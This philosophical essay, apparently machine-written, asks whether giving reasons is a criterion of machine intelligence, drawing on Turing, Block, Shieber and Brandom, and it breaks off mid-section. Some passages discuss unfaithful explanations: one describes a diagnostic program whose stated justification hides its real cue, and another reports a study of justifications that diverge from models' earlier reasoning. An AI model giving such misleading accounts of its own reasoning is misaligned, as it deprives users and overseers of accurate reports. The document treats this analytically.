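# Whether the ability to give reasons is a criterion of machine intelligence

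## The two questions and the terms they use

The reason-giving criterion is the claim that a system counts as intelligent only if it can justify its answers, however accurate they are. The question became practical when engineers began to train programs on examples instead of writing the rules themselves. A trained program can work very well and still be an opaque model, one whose internal workings do not show users why it gave a particular output. Axios, in *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017), described leading researchers as split over whether superhuman machines should have to explain themselves or whether an excellent but mysterious answer would be enough.

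Some people who distrust such machines also claim that machines would be safe if engineers confined them to programmed movement and prevented them from making deductions or influencing people.

One example illustrates both claims. A patient arrives with a fever and a cough. A doctor examines her, looks at a chest X-ray and diagnoses bacterial pneumonia. A program trained on thousands of old X-rays makes the same diagnosis from the same image, and both are right. When a colleague asks the doctor why, she points to a white patch low in the right lung. The program can only output the word "pneumonia" and a number between 0 and 1. It is obviously worse than the doctor at explaining, and the criterion concerns whether that makes it unintelligent.

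### Three readings of the criterion

Keith Boone, a blogger who had worked with medical software, gave a popular version of the criterion in June 2018. He wrote that getting the right answer without being able to explain why may be trained, instinctive or even intuitive behaviour, but it isn't intelligent. He called one such program, which assigned standard diagnosis codes to medical data, "just a trained robot". His company had acquired the program and shown that it was as accurate as human coders, but never managed to build a product from it. Boone attributes this partly to the program's inability to show coders or their managers how it had arrived at a code.

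Walid Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, makes a more theoretical case in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a post for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. He imagines two robots that both evaluate 3 * (5 + 2). One contains a model of addition and multiplication, in which multiplying is repeated adding. The other has processed many worked examples and looks for the most similar one in its memory. Both output 21. According to Saba, only the robot with the model understands the expression, so only that robot can explain the result and evaluate any other expression. He also claims that a system understands something if and only if it can explain it.

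Boone and Saba make different claims. Boone treats reason-giving as a necessary condition of intelligence, so a single intelligent being that cannot justify its answers would refute him. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer offers a candidate in his 2026 blog post *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*. Native speakers of English, including children, choose correctly between "he" and "him", although few of them know what an accusative is, and that doesn't make them stupid. A defender of the criterion can reasonably reply that these speakers can justify plenty of other things they say, but this works only if the criterion concerns a general capacity. The pronouns are a real counterexample to Boone's stricter requirement of an explanation "for any given decision instance".

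As a sufficient condition, the criterion says that anything able to justify its answers is intelligent. A system that produced good justifications but plainly lacked intelligence would refute it. One example is the philosopher Ned Block's table of ready-made answers, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, with ready-made reasons stored beside them. Saba accepts the corresponding claim about understanding, that anything able to explain its answers understands them. Writing when OpenAI's o1 was the newest model, he believed that the architecture of neural networks ruled out both explanation and understanding. Meyer has since asked the free versions of Mistral, Claude and Gemini to translate a sentence as "he sees her" and then to explain the pronouns. They gave precise explanations fitted to the example. By Saba's two-way rule, these systems understand, contrary to his view of neural networks.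 Saba could answer that the explanations are not genuine, but he would then need a test of genuineness that goes beyond giving the explanation.

The weakest reading treats reason-giving as evidence of intelligence. Suppose 90 per cent of students who understand a proof can explain its steps, but only 30 per cent of those who memorised it can. A good explanation then multiplies the odds that a student understands the proof by three (0.9/0.3). Individual exceptions, such as a student who understands the proof but can't explain it or one who explains it well without understanding it, don't refute this reading. It would be refuted if, across a whole population, good explanations were no more common among the intelligent than among the rest, so that the ratio fell to one. This could happen if every student were given model explanations to memorise, because those who didn't understand the proof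 could then explain it as well as those who did. Reason-giving may therefore be good evidence about people but weaker evidence about a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text and then tuned to answer questions), since its training text contains many explanations written by people.

### What "why did you say that?" can ask for

The colleague who asks the doctor why may want a justifying reason, one that supports the answer whether or not it helped produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes such reasons, roughly, as those that favour an action in the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer. The white patch on the X-ray is a justifying reason for the diagnosis. It supports the program's output as much as the doctor's, and would do so even if the program had ignored it.

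A causal explanation states what produced the answer. Suppose the hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, the scanner leaves a small mark on each image, and the program has learned that images with the mark usually carry the label "pneumonia". The mark then explains the output, but it is a bad reason to believe the diagnosis. If engineers added a feature that printed "white patch in the right lung" under each positive result, users would get a good justification but a false account of the cause. Only an explanation that named the mark would be faithful, meaning that it correctly reported what produced the answer.

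Tim Miller makes the same distinction in his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), where a justification explains why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system made it. Because of this difference, justifications can be misused. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explainable AI, gives the example of a system that tells users it is based on input from the best physicians in the country. This may persuade them to adopt the system, but it tells them nothing about its weaknesses.

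*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) argues that people who ask why an answer was given usually want a justification, meaning reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense. People do not report their neural activity when someone asks them why they said something, so it would be odd to fault a language model for failing to report its activations. This seems right about conversation, but it is less convincing for a hospital that wants to know whether the program will still work after the portable scanner is replaced, because only the causal explanation answers that.

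Boone's post moves between the two questions. He requires a machine to explain how it reached its decision, which is a causal demand. He admits that people rely a lot on gut feeling, but excuses them because they can at least argue for their decisions, which is only justification. A fair comparison would hold machines and people to the same standard.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) provides some evidence of how far a machine's justification can differ from the reasoning before it. The study gave nine language models 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas. One of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also classified the kind of argument in the text written before each verdict and in the justification given after it. The comparison excluded one model whose reasoning was encrypted. Each of the others switched to a different kind of argument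 on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. This does not show that the justifications were false, because a person can have two good arguments for one conclusion, and the text before the verdict may itself misreport what produced it.

"Why did you say that?" can also be a request to accept responsibility. The colleague may want the doctor to stand behind her diagnosis, meet objections, and answer for the result if the patient gets worse. For Henselmans and colleagues, justification requires taking responsibility and letting others challenge the stated reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and the philosophy of language, endorses the view that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. If that is correct, and if the criterion requires responsibility, then every machine fails it regardless of what it can do. But failing for that reason would not show a lack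 of intelligence. A medical student who spots the pneumonia bears little responsibility for the diagnosis, since a supervising doctor signs it off, and this doesn't count against the student's intelligence.

### Performance and understanding

Meyer and Saba could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the machine is intelligent. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces many such disputes to different assumptions about what intelligence or understanding requires, and only in small part to different evidence. For the reason-giving criterion, the choice between two senses of "intelligence" matters most.

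In one sense, intelligence is successful performance across tasks. *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, a student thesis in philosophy by Guan, sets out a version of this view that draws on Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook. An agent A takes actions B(A) in an environment E, and a function P scores how well those actions serve its ends. The agent is intelligent if P[B(A), E] is above some threshold D. The formula has no term for reasons. The X-ray program qualifies if its diagnoses are right often enough, and explanations count only where explaining is the task. On this definition, the ability to give reasons is not necessary for intelligence.

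Guan rejects the definition because good performance sometimes happens without intelligence. A student may solve a mathematics problem by blindly following the procedure the teacher taught. Someone may make a lot of money because house prices in the neighbourhood went up. These are fair counterexamples, but they don't obviously favour reason-giving. The student can recite every step of the procedure but probably can't cope when the problem changes.

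Choi makes that ability the centre of his definition. He measures the intelligence density of a system as

I = log N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length of its complete description. A table of the hundred single-digit products takes about 700 bits, which gives a density of roughly 0.01, and the density shrinks as the table grows to cover longer numbers. A written procedure for long multiplication stays the same length however long the numbers get, so its density rises without limit. Choi says that a system of this kind knows multiplication. It need not be able to justify a single product. In his scheme explaining is a further domain of outputs, where the same test applies again. Saba, by contrast, thinks that true generalisation requires understanding and that understanding brings explanation with it. Whether the two come apart in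 practice is something cases can settle.

In the other sense, intelligence is understanding, and here the criterion is much more plausible. To understand why the patient is ill, a doctor must grasp how the bacteria, the fever and the white patch are connected, not just believe correctly that the illness is pneumonia. A doctor who grasps this can normally say what supports the diagnosis and what would have changed her mind, such as an identical patch on an X-ray from five years ago. If understanding partly consists in such abilities, a being with none of them doesn't understand. But the necessary condition must allow exceptions, because a doctor who loses her speech after a stroke may understand the X-ray as well as ever.

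A definition of machine understanding can also require a machine to give reasons without making any claim about intelligence. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) sets five tests of whether a machine understands a statement. The machine must check the statement and report a verdict with a reason, connect the statement's terms to things already on record, derive consequences traceable to premises, act on the statement, and mark the limits of what it holds. The paper explicitly makes no claim that a system passing all five would be intelligent in any wider sense.

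Trust is also a separate matter. Hardly anyone can say why a handwritten 2 looks like a 2, but the blog post *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn’t excuse your uninterpretable model* (2021) still defends interpretable models because users can more easily tell when to trust them. The coders in Boone's story had a good reason not to rely on a program that could not support its codes, but Boone drew a conclusion about intelligence from it.

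### The restriction and its three parts

The safety claim fits badly with the criterion. A machine that justifies its diagnosis to a doctor has to work out what supports the diagnosis, and the point of telling her is to affect what she believes. A machine without deduction and social influence can do neither. Someone who holds both claims must accept that safe machines will be unintelligent, which may be what they want. The personal blog post *stupid machines please* comes close to that wish. Its writer does not want a machine more intelligent than she is, and wants to keep trust and relationships out of her dealings with machines. The full combination of limits is best treated as a popular idea with no particular author.

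Each limit is a capability restriction, meaning a safety measure that leaves an ability out of a machine instead of trying to make the machine use it well. The limits differ enough that a person could accept one and reject the others.

Programmed movement is motion in which people have fixed every step, or every response to a sensor, in advance. An example is a laboratory arm that carries blood samples along one path from a rack to a centrifuge. This limit is already common practice, and The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* described industrial robots as still largely "dumb". But the limit doesn't apply to the X-ray program, which has no moving parts.

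"No deduction" is harder to define. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) quotes Descartes, who distinguished deduction from intuition, the immediate grasp of something clear. The paper likewise distinguishes reasoning, which it treats as a search through explicit steps, from memorisation and comprehension, which can both produce correct answers without such steps. In this sense, an X-ray program that goes from image to label in a single pass performs no deduction, so the ban would not apply to it. A wider ban, on every conclusion that people have not stored in advance, would apply to both the program and a pocket calculator.

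Removing deduction can also make a machine more dangerous. Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* considers a robot that a child tricks into sending a ball through an open window. The article argues that robots must reason explicitly about the consequences of their actions and the intentions of the person giving the order to handle such instructions. Bundy's *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2016) likewise argues that the threat comes from machines that are too dumb. How far this argument applies depends on the machine. The laboratory arm takes no instructions from children, so it loses nothing by being unable to reason about them. There are also milder options than a ban. The Next Web (2018) reported on a white paper about "artificial stupidity", which proposed making a general AI safer by capping its computing power and memory or by limiting it to human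 levels of skill on certain tasks.

Social influence is any effect of a machine on what people believe, feel or do, intended or not. If the doctor prescribes antibiotics because of the program's output, the program has affected the patient's treatment without moving anything itself. Bryson (2010) counts even a digital assistant that only listens and talks as a robot, because it changes the world through the people it talks to, and adds that such agents can buy goods online, which causes physical objects to move. Limiting a machine's movement therefore does little by itself when people act on what it tells them. A complete ban on influence would rule out every machine whose output anybody reads, so a usable limit has to single out particular kinds of influence, such as deliberate persuasion or simulated friendship.

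## Turing's oral examination and Block's table of ready-made answers

René Descartes held an early view similar to the claim that giving reasons is sufficient for intelligence. In part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined machines built to look and act like people and offered two tests for telling them apart from real people.

Descartes's first test was conversation. He thought a machine could utter words, even in response to what someone did to it, such as a cry of pain when touched in a certain spot. But he thought it could never arrange words in new ways to answer the sense of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human beings can. His second test was range. A machine might do some things better than any person, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. He argued that reason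 is a universal instrument that serves in every situation, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it practically impossible for one machine to contain enough arrangements for every situation in life, though he did not claim that the idea of such a machine was contradictory.

### The sonnet examination

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a test based entirely on conversation. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing meant the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Later philosophers still asked whether passing the test is sufficient for intelligence.

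The part of Turing's paper closest to the reason-giving criterion is his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answers by dropping the human competitor from the imitation game, leaving only an examiner and a witness. He points out that people already use this kind of oral examination, or viva voce, to discover whether someone really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

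The witness in Turing's example has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the witness objects that nobody would want the comparison. The examiner gets the witness to admit that Mr Pickwick is, in a way, a reminder of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The witness replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

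Each question changes something about the line and asks what would follow. "Spring" has the right associations but breaks the metre, while "winter" fits the metre but ruins the compliment. A student who had memorised the poem and a paragraph of commentary would probably have nothing prepared about winter. The question about Christmas is harder to prepare for because it is an objection to the previous answer, which the student would have had to foresee. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that kept answering like this "an easy contrivance". He took that phrase to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

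The witness gives justifying reasons throughout, which defend the wording without reporting how the poet arrived at it. A poet who wrote "summer" only because it was July could give the same answers. The examination therefore tests whether the witness grasps what supports a choice, but not whether the witness can explain what caused it.

Turing also wrote that people who are told how a machine could do something tend to think the method "really rather base". He regarded this as a prejudice, since any machine's method must be mechanical. The complaint seems fair, however, for a method Ned Block later described, in which the machine looks up its replies in a table of ready-made answers.

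### A table of every sensible conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block begins by strengthening the view he wants to refute. Human judges are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considers a definition that doesn't depend on a judge, on which conversational intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He grants that someone could define "sensible" without circularity, then describes a machine that has this capacity but is not intelligent.

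Block imagines a list of every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words. A very large team of programmers goes through it and keeps the strings that read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they give that party a definite personality, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha's. They record the remaining strings on tape.

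An examiner types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The examiner types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one of those and types its fourth sentence. The machine continues this way until the hour is over.

The machine answers a demand for reasons as it answers any other sentence, by looking up a reply. Some of its strings contain the sonnet, the question about a spring day and the reply that it wouldn't scan, and longer ones continue with winter and Mr Pickwick. Because the programmers have prepared for everything the examiner could type, the strings include a response to every challenge to an earlier reply, even "Why?" typed ten times in a row. The machine can therefore give a sensible defence of everything it says, yet according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster",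 and all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers.

A defender of the criterion might require the machine to explain faithfully what produced each answer, as well as justify it. Aunt Bertha's tape would fail because, speaking as Aunt Bertha, it would claim to have thought about the metre. But the programmers could also record true reports, so that when asked how it chose its reply, the machine would type that it had matched the conversation against a list. It would then meet both demands even though it only looks up its answers.

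Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could respond identically to every possible input even though only one was intelligent.

Block holds that a programmed machine could be intelligent, and that its programmers could not always claim the credit. If engineers equip a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until people discover his method. This is perhaps Block's most persuasive example, because the discovery should change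 anyone's opinion of the man even though the moves are the same.

Block says that Martians could be fully intelligent even if their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours. He excludes one kind of processing without prescribing another, and admits that he can't say much about what the lookup machine lacks beyond a certain "richness". That is a real gap, but it doesn't make the behavioral definition of intelligence correct, just as we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one.

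Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces the idea behind Block's table to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy about a machine with a "suitable dictionary" of responses. John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) is broader than Block's. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese answering Chinese questions by following written rules, and concludes that no program can understand anything merely by manipulating symbols.

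### How big the table would be

A keyboard with 30 characters can produce 30^100, or about 10^148, different conversations of only 100 characters. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so if each atom could store one conversation, storing them all would take about 10^68 universes.

Most of those strings are gibberish, which the programmers could leave out of Aunt Bertha's replies, but the number of sensible strings is still enormous. Block supposes that 10^15 twenty-word sentences make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 strings. Choi calculates 10^400 entries for a 100-word conversation drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Such a table has an intelligence density of effectively zero, however convincing its replies are.

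Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim must hold in every conceivable case. He is right on this point. He also tries to make the machine less fantastic. The programmers could merge strings with the same beginning into a branching tree, or restrict the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English. He adds that the tapes might even fit into a space the size of a human head if matter in some part of the universe were infinitely divisible.

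Block's lookup machine has a separate arrangement for each occasion, which Descartes thought impossible in practice. The number of entries it would need supports his view, but Block's argument concerns only what is conceivable.

### What questioning can prove

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the lookup machine is conceivable and that passing Turing's test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. He then asks what an examiner can conclude about a machine that could actually exist.

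His model is the interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose someone claims that two enormous networks have different structures, and you can't check this yourself. You secretly choose one of the networks, shuffle it so that only its structure remains, and ask the claimant which one it was. If the structures differ, the claimant can work out the answer every time, but if they are the same, the claimant can only guess and will be wrong about half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in all k rounds is 1 in 2^k, so ten correct guesses in a row would happen about once in a thousand attempts.

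Shieber treats conversation similarly. Say that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning. An examiner picks k of them at random and accepts the machine if it responds sensibly to more than three quarters. The probability of accepting a machine that lacks the general capacity is then less than

e^(−k/16).

For 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27.

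This deals with lucky guessing, but Block's machine doesn't guess, so Shieber needs a second step. A machine that relies on memory must store replies for a large share of all possible conversations, and their number grows exponentially with length. Shieber uses a result from physics to put the information capacity of the universe at about 10^120 bits, and to be safe he allows 10^200. Ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, so a conversation of log2(10^200) characters, or about 670, would exhaust any table that could exist. That is about 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute.

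By this count, 100 characters of ordinary English allow only 2^100 conversations, or about 10^30, far fewer than the 10^148 possible when gibberish is included. The argument still holds, because the number of conversations passes the number of atoms at around 270 characters. According to Shieber, the physical limit also holds however finely matter can be divided, which rules out Block's head-sized tapes.

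An oral examination convinces only the person who asks the questions. Someone who reads a transcript can't tell whether the questioner kept to topics the machine was known to handle well, which computer scientists call a "cooked demo". Turing's printed dialogue about the sonnet is therefore no evidence about any witness. An oral examination is better evidence than a written defence because the examiner chooses each question after hearing the last answer.

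Block is still right that intelligence does not consist in being able to defend one's answers, since a conceivable machine has that ability without being intelligent. Shieber restores the view that giving reasons is evidence of intelligence, and for machines that could exist he makes it extremely strong evidence against pure memorisation. He does not show that every machine that passes by other means is intelligent, and he says that some other argument against the test might succeed. Block himself suggests another supposedly unintelligent device, a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body and so types whatever you would type. It needs no gigantic table, so Shieber's calculation does not apply to it, but it is much less clear that this device lacks intelligence. Block later told Shieber that a related claim, about a machine that simulates a person's psychology,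 went too far.

### Language models under examination

A large language model can't be Block's machine. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds about 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or roughly 2^44. By Shieber's measure, a table of that size would be too small to cover even 44 characters of free conversation, or about nine words.

A model could still have memorised the answers to common questions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares this to a multiplication table that stops at 12 times 12 and so has no answer to 13 times 12. Researchers can look for memorisation by giving a model inputs unlike those in its training text, but there is so much of that text that they often can't tell whether a question appeared in it. Turing's questions about the sonnet have been in print since 1950, so they are now a poor test of a language model. An examiner would do better to ask for a new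 poem and challenge its wording.

Recent claims that models pass the test rest largely on conversations less searching than Turing's oral examination. In their Nature comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. According to an extract on the website Briefly, part of their evidence is that in March 2025 people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they judged actual humans to be. Chen and colleagues also cite the models' work in mathematics and science, which is better evidence of ability. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) sorts what its interrogators asked into categories that include the weather, daily activities, specialised knowledge and direct accusations of being a bot. Talking convincingly about the weather is weak evidence that a model could give reasons for the wording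 of a line of verse.

Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". Ordinary users have friendly conversations and often judge a model to be intelligent. Experts who probe for particular weaknesses expect more and often fail it. Rapaport concludes that some models sometimes pass some versions of the test. In March 2023 he asked Google's Bard for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a subject taken from Turing's paper, and received fourteen lines without rhyme or iambic pentameter. Bard was an early system, so its failure is weak evidence about current ones.

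Unlike Block, Rapaport wants judges to consider only a system's output, partly because they might deny that the system is intelligent if they learned that "donkey work" had produced it. Block would reply that they might be right to deny it, as people are right to revise their opinion of the man who copies chess moves. A judge in Turing's game has to proceed as Rapaport advises, since the judge can't see inside the machine. But this doesn't settle whether the verdict is true, and Rapaport himself says that people taking a system to be intelligent doesn't mean that it is.

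Rapaport also considers what happens when someone asks a model why it gave an answer. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT to explain its use of female pronouns in a translation about Vera T. Sós, and it replied that Vera is a feminine name. Rapaport wonders whether such a reply is an explanation or an after-the-fact rationalisation, and suspects that people's accounts of themselves may be no better. The reply would earn credit in Turing's examination either way, because the name supports the choice of pronoun. The examiner can't learn from the conversation alone whether the reply also gives the cause of that choice, so researchers have had to design separate experiments on models' self-explanations to find out.

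## Brandom's parrot and the view that concepts require reasons

Turing wanted his oral examination to expose people who had learnt something "parrot fashion". The philosopher Robert Brandom uses an imaginary parrot to argue that a being that can't take part in giving and asking for reasons has no concepts. If he is right, being able to give reasons is necessary for at least one important part of intelligence.

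In *Tales of the Mighty Dead* (2002), Brandom explains an idea from Wilfrid Sellars's essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to make the sound "That's red" exactly when a person would report that something is red. The parrot is then as accurate as the person, so any difference in understanding must come from something other than accuracy.

### What the parrot lacks

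The parrot and the person share what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, which means that each reliably responds differently to red things than to other things. Nobody could learn about the world by observation without such dispositions, but they are extremely common. Iron rusts in some environments and not in others, so in a thin sense it sorts environments into two kinds. Thermostats and land mines respond reliably too. Since iron has no concept of dampness, a theory of concepts has to explain what the person has besides such a disposition.

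According to Sellars and Brandom, the person knows how "That's red" connects with other claims. She can tell that a red thing is coloured, that it isn't green, and that anything scarlet is red. The parrot makes none of these connections. Its squawk means nothing to it, though people can draw conclusions from the squawk as they do from a measuring instrument's reading.

This view of concepts, called inferentialism, holds that a concept's content is its role in inferences, so having the concept means knowing what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. This knowledge is practical. A child has to use the rule that red excludes green, for instance by objecting when someone calls a red brick green, but she doesn't have to state it. Sellars's "space of reasons" is the practice of justifying, and being able to justify, what one says. Brandom uses "sapience" for the conceptual understanding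 this practice involves, and contrasts it with sentience, the capacity to feel and perceive, which a living parrot has.

Inferentialists accept that people can tell a tomato is red just by looking, without inferring it, and Brandom agrees that their reports are "noninferential" in that sense. But he thinks a language couldn't consist entirely of such reports, because a sound from which nothing follows isn't a report of anything. He compares such a sound to a wheel that turns nothing else.

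### Commitment, entitlement and keeping score

Brandom finds a further idea in Sellars that Sellars did not carefully separate from the point about inference. A person who says "That's red" also endorses the claim. She undertakes a commitment, and other people may ask what entitles her to it.

*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) retells Brandom's example of a red berry, which can be turned into a short conversation. Anna and Ben are picking fruit when Anna points to a berry and says, "That one's ripe." Ben asks how she knows. "It's red," she replies, "and red raspberries are ripe." These further claims would entitle her to the first one if they survived any objections. Ben objects, "But this is a blackberry bush, and red blackberries aren't ripe."

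Anna can defend her claim by showing that the bush is a raspberry after all, or she can withdraw it and agree that the berry isn't ripe. She can't agree that the berry is a red blackberry, accept what Ben says about red blackberries and still call it ripe, because those claims are incompatible.

Ben and Anna each keep track of what the other is committed to and entitled to say, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. He distinguishes the commitments a speaker acknowledges from those that follow from her words together with other claims, whether or not she notices. When Anna said that the berry was red, she took this as a reason to think it was ripe. Ben knew what kind of bush it was, so he took her words to commit her to the claim that the berry was unripe.

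Withdrawing a claim also affects what comes later. If Anna puts the berry in with the ripe fruit ten minutes later, Ben can remind her that she took her claim back. Nobody could hold the parrot to its words in this way. If it squawked "That's red" and then "That's green" at the same tomato, its training would have failed, but it wouldn't have contradicted itself.

Speakers can also decline to commit themselves. Sellars illustrates this with a story about John, who works in a tie shop. After the shop installs electric lights, John often calls a tie green and then finds in daylight that it is blue. He learns to say "It looks green" instead. Brandom points out that John is still inclined to call the tie green, but withholds his endorsement because he knows the lighting makes him unreliable. John can do this only because he already knows how to claim that something is green.

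### What the argument proves

Brandom argues that having the concept of red requires knowing what follows from something's being red, what supports it and what it rules out. The parrot responds reliably to red things but knows none of this, so on his view it lacks the concept, and would still lack it if its responses were more accurate.

This conclusion concerns conceptual understanding rather than problem-solving in general. The X-ray program that outputs "pneumonia" resembles the parrot because it doesn't know that pneumonia is a disease or that healthy lungs rule it out, but it may identify the disease as often as the doctor does. Boone's conclusion that such a program isn't intelligent needs the further premise that intelligence requires conceptual understanding. The parrot example doesn't support that premise, and anyone who defines intelligence as successful performance will reject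 it.

Unlike Boone, Brandom requires only a general ability to use a concept in reasoning. A person can have this ability and still be unable to justify a particular judgement. The chicken sexers Brandom discusses elsewhere reliably sort chicks without knowing how they do it, but they still know what follows from a chick's being female.

The most doubtful part of the argument is its account of what concepts are. A toddler may call tomatoes red and deny that they are green without knowing that scarlet is a shade of red. It would be more natural to say that she has part of the concept of red than that she has none of it. An inferentialist can accept this, but then a machine might have part of a concept too.

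Other philosophers explain meaning by the intentions behind words. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends an argument of this kind and rejects the reply that relations between concepts could supply meaning by themselves. On such a view, the parrot's squawk is meaningless because the bird doesn't intend to tell anyone anything. Giving reasons would then be at most a sign of understanding, and Brandom's argument would no longer show that it is necessary for understanding. Still, inferentialism has the advantage of identifying something that the person can plainly do and the parrot can't.

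### Whether language models make claims

Suppose the trainer also taught the parrot to answer "yes" when asked whether a red thing is coloured, "no" when asked whether it is green, and "because it's scarlet" when asked why it is red. A large language model can do far more than this, such as explain why redness is a sign of ripeness in a raspberry but not in a blackberry. The inferentialists who deny that models understand language therefore rely heavily on the idea of endorsement, and say that a model commits itself to nothing.

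A common example is the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that anyone who asserts it is also committed to the claims that France is a sovereign country and that Paris is a city in France. The paper uses such commitments to introduce a measure of how stable a model's claims are. But according to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), a model that outputs the sentence has made no commitment that it is prepared to defend. It also reports the contrary view of Gubelmann, who thinks that models do enter some norm-governed practices through alignment training and learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape later ones.

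Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, agrees with the article he discusses that models don't undertake commitments. The argument relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one. A music box that never plays a wrong note behaves in accordance with the score, but it isn't trying to get the tune right. Sambrotta thinks models are similar. Children learn to speak among people who treat what they say as right or wrong and expect them to answer for it, whereas models learn which words tend to follow which. In his view, feedback during training only adjusts those statistics.

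Sambrotta accepts that models offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but he calls this a simulation of assertion. He rejects the idea that a chatbot might be asserting things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesperson does, because usually no identifiable person takes responsibility for the content. He also rejects the suggestion that models are at an early stage of assertion, like small children. He argues that small children are partly sensitive to the norms of inference, whereas models respond to norms of a different, statistical kind.

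The appeal to statistics proves less than Sambrotta needs. A neuroscientist could describe a child's learning entirely in terms of connections between neurons, without mentioning right or wrong, but that wouldn't show that the child follows no rules. If a similar description counts against a model, there must be some other difference between the two, which for Sambrotta is the child's place among people who hold her to what she says. His case therefore depends mainly on how communities treat speakers and only a little on how language models work.

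*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) distinguishes inference from association in a way that depends less on the community. It says that only certain non-rational interventions can change an association. The parrot's trainer can break its habit by withholding food, but not by mentioning the lighting. A model that changes its answer when a user mentions the blackberry bush at least appears to respond to a reason. Whether it really does depends on how it gets from the question to the answer.

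Inferentialism doesn't automatically count against machines. Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026) takes an inferentialist approach to language models, and Sambrotta cites it among proposals that conceptual understanding might exist without feeling. Many people hold the opposite view. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) quotes the physicist Roger Penrose, who says that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness. Brandom's account of what the parrot lacks gives some support to the idea of understanding without feeling, because it refers to consequences, evidence and incompatibilities but not to feelings. The parrot is sentient without being sapient, and a machine might conceivably be the reverse. Sambrotta replies that models lack more than sentience, because they can't be in the position of someone who has undertaken a commitment.

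The philosopher Pete Wolfendale holds a version of a middle position, and Belshaw drew on it for the title of a post, *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*.

### One model under pressure

Muhammad tested whether a model would take responsibility for changing its mind. In November 2025, he asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, treated its answer as a set of commitments, and challenged it twice.

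Claude's original answer opposed a ban. Muhammad found four commitments in it: that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies, that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort", that they also carry real risks, and that regulation is therefore better than a ban.

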